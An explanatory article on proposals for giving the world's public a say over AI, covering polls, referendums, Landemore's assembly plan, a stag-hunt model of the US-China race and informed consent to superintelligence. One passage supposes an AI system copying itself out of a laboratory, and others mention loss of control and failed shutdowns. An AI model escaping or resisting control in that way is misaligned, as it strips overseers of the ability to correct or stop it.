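# Worldwide referendums on AI and collective consent among connected minds

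## What would a worldwide vote on AI decide?

A worldwide referendum on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a vote in which people in every country answered the same question about how AI may be built or used. Nobody has held one, or a binding worldwide vote on any other subject, so the evidence about how one might go comes from smaller votes, opinion polls, experiments and written proposals.

The idea arises because a small number of people make decisions about AI that affect nearly everyone. A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Some of them intend to build superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks. Governments can restrain these companies or encourage them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US President Donald Trump rejected calls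 for a slowdown, arguing that the United States leads China and should stay ahead. That choice also affects people in other countries, who have no vote in American elections.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in August 2026 that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI had already written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems, but admitted it did not know how to design the mechanism. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and wrote that society must decide those limits. As Constantin pointed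 out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists first signatories ranging from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve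 Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

The two conditions are independent. The public could still refuse a system that scientists agree is safe, for example because of its effect on work or the distribution of power. But the statement contains no threshold for "strong" buy-in, and no indication of which public has to be persuaded or how to find out whether it has been. A run of favourable polls, an election or a referendum might count.

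The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which included a sentence on the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. 64% said it should never be developed, or only once somebody had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% chose "never" and 34% chose "only after confirmation". Another 16% were content with normal business development or the fastest possible development, and the pollsters classed 16% as ambiguous. Opposition was stronger among people who did well on a quiz about what AI can currently do (72%) than among those who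 did badly (49%).

Campaigners' summaries of the polling are less precise than the data. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure seems to rest on a finding in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include people who would leave the matter to ordinary business and people who were not sure. In the same announcement, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", and added that the institute had asked. Its survey of 2,000 American adults is reasonable evidence about American opinion in one week of 2025, but not about opinion in India or Nigeria.

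### Decisions that could go on a ballot

"AI" is too broad a subject for a ballot paper. Voters could decide whether anyone may build a certain kind of system, how fast development should go, what rules a system should follow, where people may deploy it, or who should share in the gains.

A voter asked only "Should superintelligence be banned?" could not tell whether the ban would be permanent or conditional. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban that would be lifted once its two conditions were met.

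A question about the pace of AI development is harder to word, and US polls show how much the wording matters. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or should slow down or stop. The 55% figure comes from a mid-September CBS News/YouGov poll that simply asked about the speed of AI research and development. About a week later, Quinnipiac University found 77% with a question that let people choose to stop or slow development "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives both a reason for the restriction and a condition for ending it. News between the two polls may account for part of the 22-point gap, but the gap is far larger than sampling error would explain (the margins were ±2.5 and ±3.5 points).

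Questions about how an AI system should behave and where it may be used come up many times in the making of a single product. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, approach both through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Some developers train their models on a written list of values, or "constitution". Bachmann and colleagues treat drafting it as an election in which the values are the candidates and the winning set becomes the constitution. They also argue that each use of an AI system needs its own authorisation, since companies often repurpose these systems. For example, a population might accept a model in a hospital but reject the same model as a filter for job applications.

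Sharing the gains from AI looks most like ordinary politics. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to such a fund. Voters can decide whether they want one without a theory of machine intelligence. Unlike a national electorate, however, a world electorate would have to decide whether a fund built from American companies' shares should pay out to Americans or to everybody.

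Bachmann and colleagues divide AI development into eight stages at which the people affected could have a say: authorising the use, collecting data, labelling the data, choosing the model's architecture, setting the training objectives, aligning the model with human values, deciding whether to deploy it, and adjusting its behaviour once it is running. They concede that the details of an architecture are too technical for a public vote, although the public may well have views on consequences such as energy use. A worldwide ballot seems best suited to authorisation and deployment, the two stages where the answer can be yes or no.

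Even there, Bachmann and colleagues prefer something more elaborate than yes or no. Under conditional authorisation, people decide in advance which tests a finished system must pass and what score counts as a pass. They choose the tests in an election with several winners. For the pass mark, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose five voters name the highest rate of failed shutdowns they would tolerate, per million attempts, and answer 0, 1, 2, 5 and 20. The median is 2. If the most permissive voter exaggerates and writes 1,000, the average jumps from 5.6 to 201.6 but the median is still 2, so that voter gains nothing by exaggerating. Bachmann and colleagues know of no existing work on choosing tests and pass marks together, and they warn that people may later disagree about whether a system has passed,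 which would call for another collective decision.

### Votes, polls and consent

Four methods of asking the public are easy to confuse:

- In a referendum, the electorate (the set of people entitled to vote on a question) itself answers a stated question. The result may bind the government or only advise it.
- In an opinion poll, researchers question a sample and estimate what the whole population thinks. Nobody outside the sample takes part, and the result has no legal force.
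- In a consultation, an organiser invites views and then decides what to do with them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed one on AI for the whole world.
- In a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population spends time learning about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations.

The Statement on Superintelligence is none of these. It is a petition, and the people who sign a petition select themselves.

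The answers also differ in what they permit. A person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down expresses a preference, and nobody has to act on it. Authorisation makes an act allowable under a set of rules. When a planning committee authorises a factory, for example, the builder may go ahead even if half the street objected. Consent is permission from someone who was entitled to refuse. A surgeon needs it from the patient, and a majority vote of other patients cannot replace it. Informed consent also requires that the person is competent, decides freely and understands what they are permitting. Collective consent is permission that a group gives through an agreed procedure and that counts as covering all its members.

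A referendum records preferences, and it can authorise action if the law gives it that force. People disagree about whether it can also give consent on behalf of those who voted no, and much of the case for a worldwide vote depends on whether it can.

Polls suggest that people want some say. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. When Bryson Gillette's respondents chose who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the leading answers were scientific organisations and government regulators. People can want the public to prevail over billionaires and still want experts to make the decisions.

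### Three kinds of connected minds

Simple models of voting treat each voter as a separate source of judgement. Real voters are connected, and "connected minds" can mean three things.

People are connected by newspapers, broadcasters, social platforms, family and friends, as they have been in every modern election. Because voters share sources or influence one another, their votes are correlated, which means they tend to be right or wrong together.

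People are also connected through AI systems, though this is much more recent. Millions of voters can ask the same chatbot the same question and get similar answers. In an AI-mediated consultation, an AI system interviews the participants or summarises their views, so each person encounters the others' opinions in the system's wording.

The most literal way to connect minds is a brain-to-brain interface, which reads a signal from one brain and delivers it to another without speech or movement. These interfaces exist only in laboratory experiments that link a few people at a time and transmit very little information, so no electorate with linked brains exists.

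### An invented ballot question

A concrete question makes the difficulties easier to see. The following one is invented, and no government or organisation has proposed it:

*"Should anyone be allowed to build superintelligence once an international inspectorate judges it controllable?"*

The proposed wording is short and sounds fair, but nearly every word in it could be read in more than one way. "Anyone" might cover only companies, or armies as well. "Build" might mean training a system in a sealed laboratory or releasing it to the public. Inspectors who must judge a system before it is built can examine only plans or weaker systems of a similar kind.

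"Superintelligence" has several definitions. The context note to the Statement on Superintelligence describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin's announcement of the same statement lowers this to "most cognitive tasks". The Sanders–Casar bill's definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that excels at cyberattacks but is poor at most other tasks might fall under the bill but not the Statement.

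"Controllable" does not specify who would control the system, so one that perfectly obeyed a single company would pass. Yet 65% of Bryson Gillette's respondents rated the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI as a good reason not to develop it, about as many as worried that it would be impossible to control. The inspectorate does not exist, so voters would have to guess who would appoint it, whether its members would decide by majority, and whether it could withdraw an approval. "Once" could mean that a single judgement opens the field to everybody, or that each system needs its own.

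A majority for "no" could amount to a total ban or to leaving things as they are, because no worldwide law forbids building superintelligence today. The "no" count would include people who want the technology never to exist, and it might also include people who think a company should not need an inspector's permission. The 30% who answered "never" in the American poll would presumably vote no, while the 34% who answered "only after confirmation" might vote yes if they trusted the inspectors. Campaigners reported those two groups as a single bloc of 64%, which this ballot would split almost in half.

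The options left off the ballot matter as much. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. Three months later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll that appears to show overwhelming support for a ban. The two polls need not conflict, since many people will choose a ban over no regulation but prefer safety standards to a ban. Whoever drafted the worldwide question could therefore change the result by including or omitting safety standards, even if no voter's views changed.

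## Who has proposed giving the world's public a say over AI?

In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. The plan was for an election rather than a referendum, so the public would have chosen the board's members and the board would have decided the invented ballot question about superintelligence. Altman did not explain who could vote or whether the board could overrule the company's managers.

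The election never took place. The public had no part in the decision by OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023, or in his return within a week. OpenAI did pay for some experiments in gathering public views. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), recalls advising its 2023 programme Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to prototype methods. She judges that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

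OpenAI's interest seems to have been real but exploratory. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could settle questions of AI policy. He asked her where such systems fail. Tang replied that the global deliberation Altman had called a "dream scenario" would have to work at several levels at once, partly through assemblies of randomly selected people.

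By October 2026, Altman was explaining OpenAI's approach to safety by saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice, and claimed that the vast majority of people would refuse the trade. The poll figures in the same article show smaller majorities, with 57% of Americans wanting immediate federal regulation and 63% wanting a pause in AI development and data centre construction.

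### Landemore's three-tier plan

Hélène Landemore of Yale University has for several years proposed ways to involve the public. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed to a long tradition of participatory policymaking, including New England town meetings, Indian village assemblies and Brazilian participatory budgeting. Landemore still thinks that, given a few years, the right course would be to deliberate in person in as many countries as possible, hold local referendums and finish with a global citizens' assembly. In August 2026 she argued that there may not be time for this, and proposed starting with something faster.

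| Tier | Who takes part | Who would run it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global consultation | Users of AI assistants, each answering an AI system | The companies that own the assistants | An interim draft within months |
| Online deliberation | People from many countries, talking to one another in real time | AI facilitators, on technology companies' platforms | A draft that people have argued over and corrected |
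| Assemblies and referendums | Local and national assemblies, voters where possible, then a global assembly | Governments, with the United Nations (UN) convening the global assembly | A text that ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier drafts |

In the consultation, Landemore would use the AI assistants people already have to ask them open questions about what, if anything, they want from AI, which uses they would rule out altogether, and who should be in charge of it and on what principles. By her figures, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Meta AI has about as many, and Gemini has more than 900 million. No government or broadcaster has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once. However, many people use more than one assistant, so adding the totals would count them more than once, and even a billion people is only about an eighth of humanity. OpenAI, Google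 and Meta do not offer these assistants in mainland China, so the plan would need Chinese companies to take part, and Landemore includes them in her appeal to technology leaders.

AI models would then turn the answers into a draft "global constitution for AI" that most people could accept, an idea Landemore credits to the researcher Michiel Bakker. She wants several companies' models to debate the draft, because their disagreements might leave a record of the positions considered and dropped. A single model's draft would be traceable only to the company that built it. She also wants results broken down by region, because an average would hide regional disagreements. Western respondents might put individual privacy first, for example, while respondents in Africa and India might care more about development and national control of data.

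A minimal statement that most of the world endorses could easily include a requirement that AI remain under human control. It is less likely to settle the parts of the invented ballot question that divide people, such as who appoints the inspectors and whether armies have to obey them. The slower tiers would have to deal with those questions.

In the online deliberation, participants would hear objections from other people as well as from a machine. Landemore adds this tier because AI models can misrepresent the range of human opinion when they summarise it, and because a constitution needs justifications that people have examined for themselves. She cites trials by Anthropic and Meta as evidence that companies can run both online tiers, though about 81,000 people answered questions in the largest trial.

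Only the third tier includes referendums. Local and national assemblies would discuss particular issues, some countries would hold votes, and the results would go to a final global assembly. Only public authorities can give the assemblies official standing and promise to act on the results, so Landemore addresses this part of the plan to governments and the UN. She does not say how the global assembly should weigh a referendum in one country against an assembly's recommendation in another, or what it should do about countries that hold neither.

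Because the tiers run in this order, the world would have something to work with if time ran out. But the companies that the constitution would govern would run the first round, and Landemore hopes the UN would stop them from controlling the last. Frazier and Landemore (2026) ended their discussion of the plan in *Scaling Laws* with representation, expertise and the power of the platforms as the hard questions. Platform power looks like the most pressing, because a later assembly can amend the first draft but will spend most of its time on what that draft already contains.

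### Why the Universal Declaration of Human Rights?

Landemore does not claim that the constitution would be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but it has gained influence over decades because governments invoke it, campaigners cite it, and states that flout it damage their reputations. She accepts that many signatories violate it every day. She argues that a shared text gives a coalition something to coordinate around, and at present neither exists.

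The comparison is fair in that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gained influence without a court behind it, but the declaration came from governments. The UN General Assembly adopted it in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The UN took nearly two decades to adopt the two treaties that turned most of its principles into legal obligations. Those treaties came into force only in 1976, and a norm that takes 28 years to become binding will not help much with an AI system that somebody intends to build in three. Landemore proposes an online consultation precisely because the world may not have decades to act on AI.

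She does suggest some quicker penalties. Countries and companies that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, access to joint safety research, and preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. But a consultation cannot impose these penalties. The states and companies that control the chips would have to agree to impose them, and those with the most chips have the least to fear from being left out.

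### The AI race as a stag hunt

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang considered how to get rivals to cooperate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. A declaration called "Pacing the Frontier", which Tang quotes in *Civic Wave* (2026), had already asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. But Landemore and Tang (2026) point out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that agreement among chief executives does not stop the race. American companies and officials argue that China will win if they slow down, and China has the same reason to fear American progress.

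Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone keeps to their post, but each of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, and a hunter goes after it only when he no longer trusts the others to stay. People often describe the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

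The table below gives the game some invented numbers. Each cell shows country A's payoff first and country B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries pace, neither gains by switching, since racing alone would bring 3 instead of 4. If both race, neither gains by pacing alone, since that would bring 0 instead of 2. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will pace. Pacing gives A an average of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better when *p* is above 2/3. If A is only 60% sure that B will pace, it will race, even though it would prefer that both pace.

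Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need assurance rather than coercion, and that assurance consists of verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators who are hired by the AI companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but a citizens' assembly that represented humanity and was independent of both the companies and national governments might be able to.

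Such an assembly could change the outcome even though it would have no power to punish anyone. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be pacing or secretly racing. A's confidence that B is pacing is 1/2, below the 2/3 A needs to slow down, so A races. Now a witness reports that it has found no racing. If the witness catches secret racing with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, A's confidence rises to 1/(2 − *d*), which exceeds 2/3 when *d* is above 1/2. A witness that catches 80% of secret racing raises A's confidence to 83%, so A slows down. One that catches 30% raises it only to 59%, so A keeps racing. The report changes A's beliefs but not the payoffs, and in a stag hunt that can be enough, provided B becomes equally confident about A.

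*d* depends on inspectors, who have to find hidden data centres and recognise an undeclared training run. A few hundred people chosen by lot cannot do that. An assembly might increase trust in the inspectors' reports, for instance by choosing the inspectors and setting the thresholds in place of the companies. Even then, the Chinese and US governments would each have to believe that the other had not influenced the selection of assembly members in its own country.

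The argument also depends on leading alone being worth only 3. If one government values it at 5, because it expects to control superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals, then racing beats pacing for that government whatever the other side does. The other side, expecting this, races too, and an honest witness would only confirm that both countries were racing. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown on the grounds that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead, which suggests that at least one government may value the lead this highly. Landemore and Tang would answer that a lone lead is worth less than it looks, because an uncontrolled system could ruin the leader as well. Whether the race is a stag hunt therefore depends partly on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence is.

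Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also thinks that a pact could work without trust between the two countries, but she wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes as well as a witness. In the table, a brake is a penalty for racing alone. A penalty of 2 would reduce the value of a lone lead from 5 to 3, which would make the game a stag hunt again. A quick public report could have a similar effect by letting the other country start racing again before the lead grew large. Both depend on a state that is willing to respond, and the assembly can only tell that state when to do so.

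### Plans for a global assembly

Plans for a standing assembly predate the argument about the stag hunt. Landemore, writing for the organisation Democracy Without Borders in early 2024, hoped that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, due to launch at the UN's Summit of the Future that September, could become a lasting part of AI governance. A coalition announced plans for the assembly, and Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that it was being set up with an initial focus on climate change and the COP30 climate conference. They believe it could educate and mobilise millions of people, and so pull the AI race back towards the public interest. Its work so far has been on climate, and The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* cites it as an early example of global deliberation on that subject.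 With a permanent body, nobody needs to found a new assembly each time a question arises, but AI has to compete with other subjects for a place on its agenda.

Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* (2024) came out alongside the same summit. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and it developed the paper with the ISWE Foundation, one of the organisations behind the permanent assembly. The paper offers five templates:

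- A group of citizens reviews the results of AI summits and scientific reports.
- An independent global assembly deliberates on AI alone.
- Organisers hold a series of dialogues in different parts of the world.
- A digital process gathers and combines the views of many people.
- Organisers of other deliberative processes add AI to their agendas.

These options differ most in who would listen to the results. A review of a summit has an obvious audience, because the governments there can be asked to reply, but those governments have also chosen the subject. An independent assembly could take up a question governments would rather avoid, such as whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, but it would then have to find somebody willing to act on its answer. Dialogues spread across many countries could include people who would never travel to a global meeting, though somebody would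 have to merge the results. Adding AI to an existing process is probably the cheapest option, but it gives the topic the least time. The digital process resembles the first tier of Landemore's later plan.

The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to feed into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss AI but do not make binding rules. Connected by Data is the campaign's interim secretariat. Supporters include the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly, and groups from India, Uganda and elsewhere. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026 and, at the end of that month, recommendations for supporting a citizens' track at the next Dialogue. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

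The people asked would be members of local communities as well as participants in global deliberation, and some of the questions would come from them. That makes the track a poor way to get the world's yes or no on a single ballot question, though it may be a better way to find out which questions people would want on the ballot. Its influence would depend on whether the diplomats at the Dialogue had to respond, and a forum without binding powers can offer little more than a response.

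### The case for local engagement

Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, and Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemocracyNext, criticised the idea of a global assembly in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that deliberation tends to be most meaningful and likely to lead to action close to the communities where AI systems are used. People there know local circumstances, and a local authority can change what it buys or permits. No global public authority can enforce an assembly's decisions. Verhulst and Chwalisz would rather put the effort into local and regional assemblies, citizens' assemblies on European Union policy, training, and local data governance.

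This argument is strong for decisions about deployment. If a city is deciding whether its schools should use an AI tutor, its parents and teachers know things that a global assembly does not, and the city can cancel the contract. The argument is much weaker for the invented ballot question. A city in Kenya cannot stop a company in California from building superintelligence, even though a loss of control there would also affect Kenyans. Local assemblies could still discuss the question, but someone would then have to take their answers to a body with power over the company, which brings back the global problem that Verhulst and Chwalisz wanted to avoid.

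Landemore's plan and the Citizens' Track both include local assemblies, so the disagreement is mostly about where to spend limited money and attention first. But the point about enforcement applies to every global proposal described here, and Landemore concedes it when she compares her constitution to a declaration that no court can enforce.

*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, raises a different objection, which also applies to local assemblies. Much research on AI and democracy concentrates on selecting people by lot to deliberate for a limited period. The essay argues for studying enduring publics instead, meaning groups that persist over time and shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a movement can keep pressing a government for years after an assembly chosen by lot would have disbanded, and that pressure may be what turns a recommendation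 into policy.

### What an assembly should leave to experts

A global assembly would also need a job its members could do. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that assemblies deal with values and conduct and leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. An assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there would be little time to consult anyone. Afterwards, it could review whether the institutions involved had acted legitimately, judging both their actions and how they made decisions against accepted norms.

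If an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory, engineers would work out how it escaped and which machines it had reached. Officials might want to shut down a data centre that also serves hospitals. Members of an assembly could help govern that decision without reading the system's code. An assembly that met a year earlier could have decided how long officials may keep the centre shut without a court's approval, and which services they must protect. Afterwards, an assembly could examine whether the officials had kept within those limits.

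A proposal for the United States divides the work similarly. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a nationally representative council of 100 people who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three AI constitutions from a pool that includes drafts by frontier AI companies, but would not write any themselves. This spares them the technical drafting but leaves much of the power with whoever chooses the drafts in the pool. Experts from government and industry would compile the council's training materials.

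Values and technical facts are sometimes hard to separate. Under the invented ballot question, voters decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, and inspectors decide whether a given system is controllable. But no inspector can show that the risk of losing control is zero. Inspectors might estimate it at one in a thousand or one in a million, and they cannot determine from evidence about the system which figure is low enough. That depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, so the assembly or the voters would need to set the limit. If the ballot left it out, the inspectors would end up setting it for everyone.

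## Can people give informed consent to something nobody fully understands?

People who voted to accept some level of risk from superintelligence would be permitting a machine that nobody has built and whose behavior its designers could not predict exactly. Medicine has a smaller version of this problem. Doctors and researchers often seek consent from people who do not fully understand what they are agreeing to, and sometimes the doctors do not fully understand it either.

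The rule that doctors must obtain informed consent came to dominate medicine during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research. Fully informed consent requires disclosure of the relevant information, competence, understanding and a free choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A doctor normally may not carry out a substantial procedure on a competent adult without adequate consent, even to help them. Research participants can withdraw at any point.

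### The ballot paper as a consent form

As a consent form, the hypothetical ballot question on letting anyone build superintelligence once inspectors judge it controllable would disclose too little. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what the particular patient would want to know. The first standard would work poorly here because many of the relevant professionals work for AI companies that want a yes vote. Under the second, a reasonable voter would want to know at least how much risk the inspectors may accept, who appoints them and what happens if they make a mistake, and the ballot paper includes none of this.

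Better disclosure would not guarantee understanding. People who join drug trials often don't grasp that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may do nothing for their own health, so they tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the risks. Voters could similarly mistake the ballot phrase "judges it controllable" for a guarantee. Some philosophers hold that consent can still be valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand and did not take it. Elections work on roughly this basis, since nobody tests voters' understanding at the polling station. But voters have a fair opportunity only if they are given an adequate explanation.

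Requiring competence would exclude young children, who may have to live with the result the longest. A parent can consent to a child's operation, but a parent's single vote in a referendum would have to cover the whole family. Voluntariness requires that people can refuse. A government that punished people for voting no would violate this requirement. Less obviously, so would a company that promised to build superintelligence whatever the result, since a no vote could not prevent it.

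The last element is authorisation. A patient authorises an operation only on herself, but a yes vote helps authorise something that will also happen to people who voted no.

In medicine, a refusal also doesn't have to be as well informed as a permission. If a patient turns down an operation because she has misunderstood the facts, her doctors still may not force it on her. A referendum, by contrast, counts a confused yes and a confused no equally. Under the medical rule, widespread confusion would mean that the public had not given permission. However, a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, while a worldwide no might deny new medicines to people who voted yes.

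### The argument from unpredictability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is among those who argue that consent to superintelligence is impossible, however good the briefing. The argument has five steps:

1. Valid consent requires people to understand what they are permitting.
2. To understand that, they need to know what the system would do.
3. Nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do.
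4. So nobody can tell people what they would be permitting.
5. So nobody can validly consent, and building the system would be an experiment on people without their consent.

Step 1 is fairly standard. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy article, holds that people must understand what they are authorising, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) applies an argument similar to the later steps to personal data. It argues that a generative model can produce so many outputs that no consent notice could describe them all, so people who agree to let a company train on their data cannot know what they have agreed to.

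*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) supports step 3 with a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof rules out, at most, predicting every decision a superintelligence makes. Yampolskiy's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose developers did not know which moves it would choose but could predict that it would try to win. He accepts that people can make better-than-chance statistical predictions about a superintelligence, and concludes that AI can become safer but never completely safe. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligence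 from the values of the machine's creators. That would help only if the machine shared those values, and whether it does is one of the things voters would most want to know.

Step 2 is therefore the weak point. To give informed consent, patients need a fair description of the possible results and some idea of how likely each one is, but they don't need to know every movement of the surgeon's hand. The argument succeeds only if nobody can provide even that much information about AI.

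Yampolskiy has since become more pessimistic. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he argued that nobody can test a system for safety unless they can anticipate what it might do. The maker of a flight-booking tool can check that it never books a departure after the traveller needs to arrive, but no comparable checks exist for a system that invents new physics. He said that nobody would be able to control superintelligence and called for a permanent ban.

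That is itself a confident prediction. If it is correct, someone can tell voters definitely that people will lose control of the machine, and voters can understand this and refuse. An honest and competent inspectorate would also never approve a system, so a yes on the invented ballot would have the same effect as a ban. The danger would be that inspectors approved a system by mistake.

### What volunteers in drug trials accept

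Nobody knows all the side effects of a new drug when the first people take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bioethicists still think informed consent is possible when this ignorance is purely a result of the early stage of the research. Researchers can tell volunteers what the animal tests found, what dose they will receive and that no human has taken the drug before. A volunteer who understands this and agrees to take part has consented to an uncertainty that the researchers described honestly. If the researchers had hidden a side effect they knew about, the consent would not be valid.

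A briefing on the ballot question could likewise admit that specialists disagree about whether anyone can control superintelligence, and that some think human extinction is likely. Someone who understood this and voted yes would have knowingly accepted a gamble. The drug-trial reply therefore refutes the general claim that ignorance rules out consent, but superintelligence differs from a drug trial in important ways.

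People can decline to join a drug trial, but nobody can opt out of a machine that affects the whole planet. An early trial also exposes only a few people. If they fall ill, everyone else is unharmed, and researchers can compare them with people who did not take the drug. A machine that affected everyone would leave no such comparison group. Researchers can also stop a trial if the effects are bad, and *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* treats such controlled conditions as part of what makes something a genuine experiment. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

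These differences matter much less for ordinary AI products. One country can delay a medical chatbot while it watches what happens in another, and a hospital can switch the chatbot off.

### Experiments on society

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, argues that people are already taking part in experiments of this kind. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to easily judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Releasing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one.

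The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the main test for these experiments. Where nobody could identify everyone affected, they would accept two substitutes: wide publication of the information a rational person would need, and the consent of a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. A consent assembly, in which people chosen by lot decide for a wider population, closely resembles the second substitute.

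Van de Poel finds both substitutes inadequate. Martin and Schinzinger do not make clear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, one member can block a project however large its benefits. If a majority is enough, the result may respect people's autonomy but is hard to call informed consent. And for some technologies the information a rational person would need does not exist. Medical researchers usually know the possible effects of a treatment, even when they are unsure of the probabilities, whereas a new technology can have effects that nobody has thought of.

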